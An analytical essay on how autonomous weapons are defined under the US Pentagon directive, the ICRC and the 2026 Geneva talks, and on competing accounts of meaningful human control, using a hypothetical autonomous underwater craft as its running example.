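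To increase the proportion of warships among approved targets, the operator needs information that the label doesn't contain, such as the sonar recording, a photograph or a list of expected ferries. If the vehicle labelled ten warships and ten civilian ships as warships, and this information led the operator to reject eight of the civilian ships and one of the warships, nine warships and two civilian ships would remain. The approval step would then greatly improve that proportion.

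People may also fail to use the information they have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can make an operator approve a wrong recommendation, or overlook something because the machine raised no alarm. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) explains that this matters more when a machine recommends a decision than when it only gathers data, because the person has to comply or refuse, and their trust in the machine affects which they do. This is dangerous when their trust doesn't match the machine's reliability.

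Supervisors' working conditions also make careful supervision harder. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) reported that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A supervisor who has seen forty correct labels in six hours of watching a screen has reason to trust the forty-first, even though a mistake there may have serious consequences.

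More automation can make people more aware of what is going on. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which people shared control of a changing task with a computer. Operators had less work and a better grasp of the situation when the computer chose among the options, but their performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when people and the computer drew up the options together than when either did so alone. This is evidence that adding a person to each step doesn't always help. The experiment doesn't show how often an operator would approve an attack on the wrong ship.

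Some evidence from combat suggests that automation bias, the tendency of operators to defer to machines, can be lethal. The Defense Science Board links systems with more autonomy to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire, and cites a study of lessons from the Patriot air-defence missile after the second Gulf War. The Board doesn't separate automation bias from poor design or training, so those deaths aren't a reliable measure of how readily operators defer to machines.

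Requiring an operator's approval can prevent an attack even when the operator sees only the software's label for the target. For example, an operator who knows that a ceasefire has begun can refuse to fire at anything. But if the software has labelled a ferry as a warship, the same operator has no reason to refuse.

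## What makes a weapon autonomous

The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It distinguishes weapons whose operator must approve each attack from those whose operator can only veto an attack, although the operator supervises the weapon in both cases. The current edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to armed craft that steer themselves and to those that people steer, whether remotely or from on board.

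In a submission to arms-control talks in Geneva, the United States quoted a definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which can do this but which an operator can override.

A weapon can therefore be autonomous even when a person supervises it. Suppose a patrolling underwater craft reports each match with its target profile, waits 60 seconds, and fires unless its operator calls it off. Even if the operator is alert, well trained and in perfect contact with the craft, it is an autonomous weapon, because it selects the ship and will attack if the operator does nothing. If it had to wait for approval before each shot, it would not be an autonomous weapon. On the ten-level scale of automation, the line falls between level 5,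 where the software needs the operator's approval, and level 6, where it only has to give the operator time to veto.

Under US policy, a weapon with a human "on the loop" is still an autonomous weapon, which is easy to miss because people often use "autonomous" to mean that nobody is watching. The mistake matters outside the Pentagon too, because the directive's definitions have entered wider public debate, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes. An official who says that a human is on the loop may be giving real reassurance about the weapon's safety, but is also confirming that the policy classes it as autonomous.

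Senior Pentagon officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before its development begins and again before troops receive it. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from this review, including those that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden attack. These still count as autonomous weapons, since otherwise they would not need an exemption.

The 2012 edition of the directive used the term "human operator", and the 2023 edition uses only "operator". Sari (2026), a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change does not let one piece of software supervise another.

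The definition also sets no minimum level of intelligence. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) explains that American officials considered existing weapons when drafting it, and that they cared about whether people could rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, not how sophisticated its reasoning was. A simple rule that compares engine noise with a stored recording could be enough.

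### A directive due for revision

The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires a yearly review, which puts the policy on a fixed schedule for the first time. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, but as of late November no replacement appears to have been published, so the 2023 definitions still seem to be in force.

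Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed rewrite would weaken the procedures around the definitions. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. CSIS is more concerned with the definition itself, and wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system and to update the definition of an autonomous weapon to match.

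The wording also matters to companies that sell software to the Pentagon. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that earlier in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in "fully autonomous" weapons. The directive has no category with that name, so if a contract used the phrase without defining it, the parties could disagree about whether it covered a weapon with a human veto.

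### Semi-autonomous weapons

The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, control when it fires and steer itself to the point of impact.

The directive classifies weapons by who chooses the target. Most homing munitions are semi-autonomous because a person usually chooses the target before launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which use autonomous functions to reach a target that a person has identified. These missiles are semi-autonomous even though the person who fires one may have no way to call it back. A weapon that chooses its own targets can be autonomous even if an operator can stop it at any moment.

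Some missiles lock on to their target only after launch, which makes their classification less certain. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker, the sensor that guides the missile, will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. It gives no figure for how likely this must be. The likelihood presumably falls the further the missile travels before the seeker switches on, since other vehicles have more time to move into view.

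The same munition can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. Suppose a missile can recognise tanks and steer itself into one. If a gunner picks out a tank and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the gunner sends it to circle over a valley and attack any tank it finds, it is autonomous. Its hardware and software are the same in both cases, so an inspector who took it apart could not classify it without knowing how the army planned to use it.

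"Specific target groups" is the phrase in the definition most open to interpretation. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, describes a missile, ATACMS, that was meant to carry smaller guided munitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition would then search for a vehicle within the group to attack. Because an operator would have selected the group, this fits the semi-autonomous category, even though software would decide which crew was hit.

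It is less clear how loosely an operator can describe a target group. A column of tanks on a particular road is specific enough. "Any enemy warship that enters this strait in the next three weeks" seems to be a description that the weapon must apply itself, to ships the operator has never seen. Calling that a target group would mean classifying nearly every autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous.

### Mines and the limits of the directive

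The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did not apply to mines or to munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided or wire-guided ones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the current edition of the directive still excludes mines, along with unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides remotely, and unarmed platforms.

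The directive's exclusion of mines limits its scope, but its definition of an autonomous weapon system has no such exception. The Navy likewise left bottom crawlers out of its UUV plan without changing the definition of a UUV. A mine that recognises a class of warship and attacks without further orders could fully meet the directive's definition, and the review procedures still would not apply to it. The exclusion is therefore not evidence that mines do not select targets.

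### The Red Cross, Britain and China

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons about as broadly as the United States does. Britain and China have both used much narrower definitions.

| Definition | What the weapon must do by itself | Does a human veto take it out of the class? | Are mines excluded? |
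|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Select and engage targets | No, expressly | From the directive, but not from its definition |
| ICRC | Select targets and apply force to them | No, on a natural reading | No |
| Britain, 2017 | Understand intent and decide what to do | No | In effect, because they are too simple |
| China, 2018 | The whole task, with no human control | Yes | In effect, because they cannot learn |

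The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Somebody activates the weapon, which later triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person operating the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. That uncertainty worries the ICRC. A mine's owner faces much the same uncertainty, so the ICRC has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

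The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention supervision. But a supervisor who can only halt an attack has not chosen its target, so a weapon supervised in this way should still count as autonomous.

British military doctrine from 2017 used a much stricter definition. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose among several courses of action to bring about a desired result without depending on human oversight, although a human could still oversee it. Few if any existing weapons would qualify. A craft that sank every ship with a particular engine noise would be automated rather than autonomous under this definition, because it would not understand the purpose of sinking them.

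British policy now emphasizes what people must do more than how sophisticated the machine is. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and human involvement that suits the context. That seems a better approach, since a simple weapon can attack the wrong ship as easily as a sophisticated one.

China's 2018 paper for the Geneva talks listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon must be lethal, carry out its whole task without human intervention or control, and be impossible to stop once started. It must also kill regardless of conditions and targets, and be able to learn from its surroundings and extend its abilities beyond what people expected. If all five are necessary, a weapon that a person could still stop would not qualify. In 2022 China used much the same list to describe the autonomous weapons it considered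 unacceptable.

This list makes more sense as a description of what to ban than of what exists. Such a ban would also be very easy to accept, because no competent commander wants a weapon that cannot be stopped and attacks indiscriminately. It would not cover the patrolling craft, which attacks only one class of warship, even if nobody could reach the craft for weeks.

### The description agreed in Geneva

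States have discussed these definitions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

In 2023 states asked a group of governmental experts to draw up the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its Dutch Chair, Robert in den Bosch, says it adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though the talks ran into the early hours of the next day. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding.

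The group developed its description from a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). That draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in carrying out those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon could still qualify if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets.

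The word "identify" was contentious. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that in September 2025 delegates were still discussing new ICRC wording on the critical functions. The Chair then restored "identify" in his next draft. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) explains that the Chair added the sentence about target parameters to answer fears that "identify" would narrow the description, but some observers were not satisfied.

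Their worry was reasonable. If an autonomous weapon must identify, select and engage targets, a government could argue that its weapon does not qualify because a person does the identifying. It could also argue that a crude weapon identifies nothing. For example, a mine that explodes under any large metal hull arguably selects and engages a ship without identifying it.

The final description is in paragraph 25 of the report. Shortly before its adoption, the Chair stated for the record how the group understood it, and the United Nations has an automatic transcript of his statement. The description covers what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its purpose or primary function. The group had considered and rejected proposals to include those criteria.

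This test seems to cover supervised weapons, as the American definition does, because supervision doesn't remove a weapon's ability to attack without intervention. It may also go further than that definition. On the Chair's account, a craft that needs approval only while it has a link to its operator would fit the description even if its owners intended never to let the link fail.

He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which serves much the same purpose as the American "specific target groups". It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined for themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. But a system that is given a class of targets and itself works out which objects within the class to attack still fits the description.

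That largely settles who selects the target when a vehicle patrols for weeks and strikes whatever matches a profile. On the Chair's understanding, the vehicle's owners have selected only a class of target, and the vehicle selects the ship. But the agreement is provisional. The Chair called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and Türkiye stressed that it was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings.

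### Judgement and control in the agreed text

The report also requires human involvement. The Chair presented it a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and summarised this part as requiring "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. The report also specifies how people are to exercise that control and judgment.

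Earlier drafts had the words in a different order. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about the July draft, refers to "human judgement and control". In September, Türkiye and the Chair both used the reversed order. If the transcripts are accurate, the change may be deliberate, because "human" would then clearly apply to judgement but not necessarily to control. A state could argue that limits built into the software count as control. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), still interprets the final text as affirming that both human control and human judgement are required.

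Human Rights Watch considers the text significantly weaker than the drafts, and blames Russia and the United States among others. The final version dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. It also dropped the requirements for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the ICRC had called essential a few weeks earlier. According to the Chair's summary, the remaining requirement is that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This is much vaguer. An engineer can test whether a target profile misidentifies one ship in twenty, but it is hard to say what test would show that a weapon's effects "can be understood".

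Some of the text is relevant to vehicles that change their own plans. Acheson reports that the December 2025 draft would have prevented a system's mission parameters from changing "significantly" without human intervention. Some participants were uneasy about this wording. The Chair said in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he had used "material" throughout his September revision because words like "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" is not obviously clearer.

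Türkiye recorded its view that the text permits autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human has already authorised. This seems right for navigation, since an underwater vehicle that reroutes around a wreck has not changed what it is allowed to attack. Self-protection is more troubling because it could include firing at an approaching patrol boat as well as steering manoeuvres such as diving to avoid a net.

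### Two years to develop an instrument

The experts' report went to a review conference of the treaty's parties, which ended early on 21 November 2026. The parties agreed to spend two years working on an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to Anews, the group of experts will draw up the instrument and advise on its legal status, and could recommend a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

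Many states had wanted more, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules within a fairly short time. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the existing treaty's parties, a majority. The ICRC cites 163 states that voted in a UN General Assembly committee in October for a call to negotiate. These figures measure different commitments, and voting for a resolution is a smaller one than accepting a negotiating mandate.

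Austria argued in September for a negotiating mandate, saying that the technology was moving too quickly for more open-ended discussion and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve what the experts had failed to resolve in their last week. In a joint statement before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots added that states should act before these weapons became entrenched in military practice. This is probably the strongest of their arguments, since armed forces rarely give up a weapon they have already bought and trained with.

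The ICRC also wants rules that go beyond existing law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it doubts that such weapons could reliably spare the wounded or those surrendering. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It wants to rule out strikes on objects such as a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but has returned to ordinary use. A ferry could change roles in the same way, and the sound of its engines would not reveal whether soldiers or tourists were aboard.

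The states on the other side denied that new law was needed. Russia argued in September that international humanitarian law already applied fully to weapons with artificial intelligence, and that it had seen no convincing reason for further restrictions or prohibitions. It agreed that human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form the control should take. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm the law exists to prevent. Reuters reports that the United States, like Russia, preferred national guidelines to binding international rules, and Khaama Press lists Israel among the opponents.

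Türkiye did not want the experts' work to become the basis for a binding instrument, and worried that the text might restrict legitimate research or force companies to share source code and training data. Some other military powers were less firm in public. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept and supported developing rules within the treaty, and Britain wanted to preserve the experts' consensus.

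Russia is right that existing law applies. An attacker who sends out an autonomous weapon must still distinguish warships from ferries and weigh the expected civilian harm. But existing law does not specify how soon before an attack a person must make those judgements, so states with different answers can all claim to be obeying it. The American directive also weakens the opponents' position, because the Pentagon issued it in the belief that the general law of war did not give its own forces enough guidance.

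The dispute over "negotiate" may matter less than it seemed to in Geneva. Even a mandate to negotiate a treaty would have required consensus on the final text, so Russia or the United States could still have blocked the treaty at the end. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The practical loss is that states no longer have to assume from the start that the result will bind them.

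### Choosing a route and choosing a target

The select-and-engage test and the US Navy's definition of a UUV describe different functions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) similarly separates a weapon's functions into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Its example of autonomous targeting is a Samsung sentry gun that uses motion detectors. By the paper's account, the gun's trigger, navigation and mobility are not autonomous, so it would not pass the select-and-engage test even though its software finds the targets.

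The Navy's definition covers propulsion, cables and how the mission is directed, while the select-and-engage test depends on who chooses the target and uses force. A craft can therefore meet one, both or neither.

| | Selects and engages targets without further intervention | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the Navy's UUV definition | A craft that patrols by itself and strikes whatever matches a profile | A survey vehicle, or an armed one that fires only on an operator's command |
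| Does not meet it | A cable-steered craft whose software fires on a match | An ordinary inspection ROV |

A navy could turn a UUV that waits for a command to fire into an autonomous weapon by installing software that lets it fire when its sensor data match a target profile. The vehicle would still be a UUV and would follow the same routes at the same depths as before.

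## What meaningful human control requires

A weapon that waits for an operator's approval is not autonomous under the US definition, even if the operator approves every attack without understanding any of them. Meaningful human control is stricter because it requires people to have enough knowledge of an attack, influence over it and responsibility for it for the attack to count as their own. It applies to every weapon, whether or not the weapon is called autonomous.

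The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. From 2013 the group published papers arguing that international law should require such control "over individual attacks". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting the idea at the centre of the debate. They suggest it spread because people can understand it without technical knowledge, because it is vague enough for governments that disagree to discuss it together, and because it lets them ask how much control a weapon needs without first settling what "autonomous" means.

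The phrase "meaningful human control" is so vague that a government can endorse it without committing itself to anything in particular. Several writers have tried to work out what it should include, but they differ a good deal over weapons that nobody can reach after launch.

### Roff and Moyes on individual attacks

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the Geneva talks, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any sense that matters. The word "meaningful" is mainly a reminder that states still have to decide what kind of control is necessary.

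The paper proposes four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for an operator to find out why it acted as it did. The user needs accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and where it will operate. Somebody must act in time and be able to intervene in time afterwards. Identifiable people must be answerable for what happens.

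The second element is easy to underrate. Even if engineers know exactly how often a patrolling craft's software mistakes a civilian ship for a warship, a commander cannot predict what the craft will hit without knowing which ships use the strait it patrols.

Under Roff and Moyes's third element, the intervention can come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A timer that disables the warhead on a set date might therefore count. But they also want people to be able to intervene, and they require a human to start the weapon while the information behind that decision is still relevant.

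Roff and Moyes set strict limits on what a single decision can cover. A general order for a campaign is not enough, because people must apply the law to each attack. A craft with four torpedoes that sank one ship would need a new order before looking for another. Roff and Moyes worry that autonomous weapons will encourage armed forces to define "attack" more broadly. If a three-week patrol of a strait were one attack, a single decision at the dockside would cover every ship the craft sank. They concede that the law doesn't define where one attack ends, and that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects.

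On answerability, Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and detect divers. A handler who fails to train or care for an animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty, and a commander could be guilty of something similar. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but the dolphins at Umm Qasr only reported what they found, so their handlers did not have to answer for a dolphin's decision to attack.

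### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more theoretical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from one person's mind to a system of people, software and hardware, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

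The first requirement is tracking, which means the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Suppose a commander wants to sink a ship because it is an enemy warship threatening a convoy. A craft that tracks this reason would attack the warship, but would hold its fire if the ship turned out to be a ferry or if the war had ended.

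The second requirement is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

A weapon can meet either the tracking or the tracing condition and fail the other. If an officer fully understands a patrolling craft and accepts full responsibility for it, but the craft cannot recognize that a ferry is passing close to its target, the tracing condition is met but the tracking condition is not. Software might also respond to all the right facts and still fail the tracing condition, because its designers have left, its operators never understood it, and the outcome cannot be traced to anyone.

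Neither condition requires a live link or a human decision at the moment of firing, so a craft that nobody can reach could in principle still be under meaningful human control. In practice, the tracking condition is very hard for such a craft to meet, because some of the relevant facts are in messages it will never receive. Its designers could make it disarm itself on the date when a ceasefire is due, but because it would be responding only to the date, this would work only if the ceasefire came on schedule.

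The account is also hard to turn into a rule, because people would have to agree on which reasons ought to matter, and an inspector would have to check that the weapon would respond to all of them. It is much easier to check whether a weapon needs approval before it fires.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with what people are needed for, and identify three roles.

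One role of the human operator is to be a "fail-safe actor", who stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Software can make mistakes that a person would easily catch. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon might therefore perform better than people on average and still make disastrous mistakes that a person would have prevented.

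Another role of the human controller is to be an "accountability attractor", someone who can be held responsible for what the weapon does. If a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, the commander may say that nobody could have foreseen the error, and the engineers may say that they could not have tested the weapon for every battlefield. Both defences might succeed, leaving no one to convict. Some people have suggested that the state could pay for the damage, but Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation cannot replace criminal punishment.

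The last role is to be a "moral agency enactor", so that someone capable of moral choice makes any decision to kill, including a decision to kill enemy sailors, who are lawful targets but still people.

They think no single rule can secure all three roles for every weapon, so they propose if-then rules that take account of what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. These rules assign each use to one of five levels, which divide the work between human and machine somewhat differently from Sheridan and Verplank's ten.

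| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Targets that people chose during planning, or crewed targets in places without civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Purely defensive systems that attack only objects, such as incoming missiles |
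| 5 | Software selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | Not compatible with meaningful human control |

Levels 3 and 4 are exceptions that states would have to agree on internationally for particular weapons and uses. Without an agreement, the stricter levels apply. The makers of a new kind of underwater weapon therefore could not take the absence of a specific prohibition as permission.

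The exception for places without civilians, such as the high seas, allows human control to drop only to level 3, where a person must still approve the attack and can check whether anyone aboard the target has surrendered or is otherwise out of the fight. The ability to wait for long periods makes a weapon less predictable, which counts in favour of levels 1 and 2. A craft that patrols for weeks and fires without contacting anyone is at level 5.

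Amoroso and Tamburrini reject "boxed autonomy", the idea that limits set before launch could be enough for human control, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target reliably traces back to a person. A salvo of missiles fired at a line of already identified tanks meets this condition, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They consider the British Brimstone missile a borderline case. In one mode it searches a "kill box", an area designated by its operator, and attacks what it finds there. It cannot loiter, so the operator must be fairly sure that there are targets in the box, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still think the missile chooses the target.

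The Royal Air Force had an earlier version of the Brimstone missile modified to let people pick targets with a laser, because it worked only in an autonomous mode that was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. If Brimstone is a borderline case even though it cannot loiter, an underwater vehicle that patrols a strait for three weeks is well outside the limit of meaningful human control.

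### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, treats control as a set of practical measures. Users must be reasonably certain about a weapon's effects where they use it, and must exercise their own judgement and intent over the use of force. The measures fall into three groups, and users would normally have to combine them.

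The first group limits the weapon. Its designers and users can restrict the types of target it may attack, where and for how long it operates, and how much damage it can do. They can also add a fail-safe that makes it stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its area. This approach suits warships better than bridges, because a warship will probably remain a military objective throughout a mission, while a bridge may stop being one without any change that the weapon's sensors could detect.

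The second group of measures controls the environment. At sea, this could mean declaring an exclusion zone for civilian ships and enforcing it. The attacker would still have a duty to consider whether civilians are in the zone.

The third group concerns people's interaction with the weapon, including their ability to supervise it, veto an attack or switch it off. This can take more staff than expected. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who recommend one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one additional safety officer. A single craft with one warhead would need three people, and ten such craft would need 21. These requirements could reduce the personnel savings a navy hoped to make by buying autonomous craft.

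Measures from one group can partly make up for weaknesses in another. If an enemy might jam the link to a weapon, its users should narrow its targets and add fail-safes beforehand. But Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon are enough. They conclude that the law seems to require human supervision in all but "the most static and predictable" settings. They leave a narrow exception for weapons that attack objects, if the other measures make the user sufficiently certain that the weapon will not endanger protected people or property. A weapon used in an enforced exclusion zone far from any shipping route might qualify, but not one used in a strait with a ferry service.

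Boulanin and colleagues also think an attack begins when somebody activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is then in direct danger. On another interpretation, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. If Boulanin and colleagues are right, the duty to call off an unlawful attack applies for all three weeks of a patrol. On the other interpretation, if a craft selects a ship and fires ten seconds later, there are only ten seconds in which to call off the attack.

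Their interpretation seems better for civilians, but it carries the risk that worries Roff and Moyes. A navy could accept that the patrol was one long attack and then argue that it needed only one authorisation. A limit on how long an attack may last would prevent this.

### Judgement instead of control

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has instead required that weapons be designed to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that American officials consider "control" misleading and too restrictive, because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input.

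The American delegation in Geneva gave a good argument for this choice. It said that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little or no judgement if he reflexively pressed a button to approve whatever the weapon recommended. It added that people can implement their judgement through automation. An officer who spends a week studying the shipping in a strait before setting a craft's target profile may well exercise more judgement than an operator who has ten seconds to respond to the word "warship".

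The United States and advocates of meaningful human control agree more than their vocabulary suggests, since Roff and Moyes also object to an operator who presses a button without thinking. The United States also objects to control that requires constant human input, but few advocates defend that version. Neither Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nor Boulanin and colleagues ask for it.

The main disagreement is over when people may make their decisions. "Judgment" can describe decisions made months before an attack, during design and testing, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still influence the outcome. Neither "appropriate" nor "meaningful" specifies how much judgment or control is required. The text agreed in Geneva in 2026 calls for both control and judgment, which leaves the question of timing open.

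Even under the American policy, Firlej and Taeihagh point out, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended must either seek more input from them or break off. A craft that cannot contact anyone can only break off. This safeguard is useful, but it works only if the craft can detect that something has gone wrong. If the war had ended a day earlier, a craft about to sink the right class of ship in the right place would detect no problem and would continue the attack.

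### The argument from lost contact

These accounts supply the parts of a simple argument against underwater weapons that choose their own targets:

1. Every attack must be under meaningful human control.
2. Such control requires the ability to intervene during the attack.
3. A submerged vehicle often cannot be reached.
4. So a submerged vehicle may not select targets itself.

The third premise is an engineering claim, plausible because radio hardly penetrates seawater and the alternatives are slow or short-ranged. But the word "often" weakens the conclusion. At most, the argument shows that a vehicle must not select and attack targets while nobody can communicate with it. It could still search alone and then come up to get permission to attack.

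The second premise is too broad. A crew cannot recall a straight-running torpedo or a shell after firing it, but if they chose the ship and had good reason to attack it, most people would say they controlled the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini put most fire-and-forget missiles at level 1 for this reason. If losing contact always meant losing control, navies would have to give up most of their weapons.

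A more defensible version would require that a person be able to intervene whenever circumstances could plausibly change enough between the last human decision and the explosion to make the attack wrong. This is close to what Boulanin and colleagues say about supervision. Very little is likely to change during a torpedo's ten-minute run towards a ship that somebody has identified, but a great deal can during a three-week patrol.

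The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, and to do what is feasible to call off an unlawful attack. A navy's lawyers might argue that calling off an attack is not feasible without a communications link. This is a poor defence, because the navy chose to send a weapon that it could not recall.

### Deciding before launch

Some people think that humans can exercise all the necessary control over a weapon before launch. The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. The philosopher Susanne Burri makes a similar point about responsibility. She argues that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible, and that a commander who uses it anywhere else is to blame. A craft that attacks one distinctive class of warship in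 an otherwise empty sea seems to support this view.

Johannes Himmelreich's account of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini also discuss, helps explain why a live link might not matter. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. The commander could give the order a week earlier and still meet both conditions.

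*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) contains the most developed proposal for deciding in advance. Under it, commanders would write an "advance control directive" before they send out an autonomous system, setting out what it may do when they cannot usefully supervise it. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves.

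She argues in part that live supervision is least useful when a system is very fast or very slow. A person cannot follow a missile defence system that reacts in fractions of a second, and no one can pay close attention for weeks to a craft that crosses the deep ocean at a few knots and almost never does anything. A commander of Patriot air-defence missiles described the same problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

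Devitt proposes using simulation to change the speed at which people see a system's decisions. Engineers could slow down a fast system's decisions so that people could work through them one at a time, and speed up a slow underwater mission so that people could judge the craft's behaviour at a human pace. Commanders would also work with the system during development, exercises and trials, and would authorise its use only once they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. The directive would act as an explicit contract. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what the system did with what its commanders had authorised.

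She calls the result meaningful human command. Commanders would remain responsible for the system without having to control it directly all the time, much as they are responsible for subordinates who are out of sight.

For the patrolling craft, a directive might name one class of warship and a closed area of water. It might also forbid the craft to fire if its microphones picked up a second set of engines nearby, and require it to disarm its warhead after ten days. A commander, a lawyer and an engineer could then spend days testing the craft against simulated ferries and fishing boats. They could think far more carefully than an operator with a minute to veto an attack, which is a serious point in favour of Devitt's approach.

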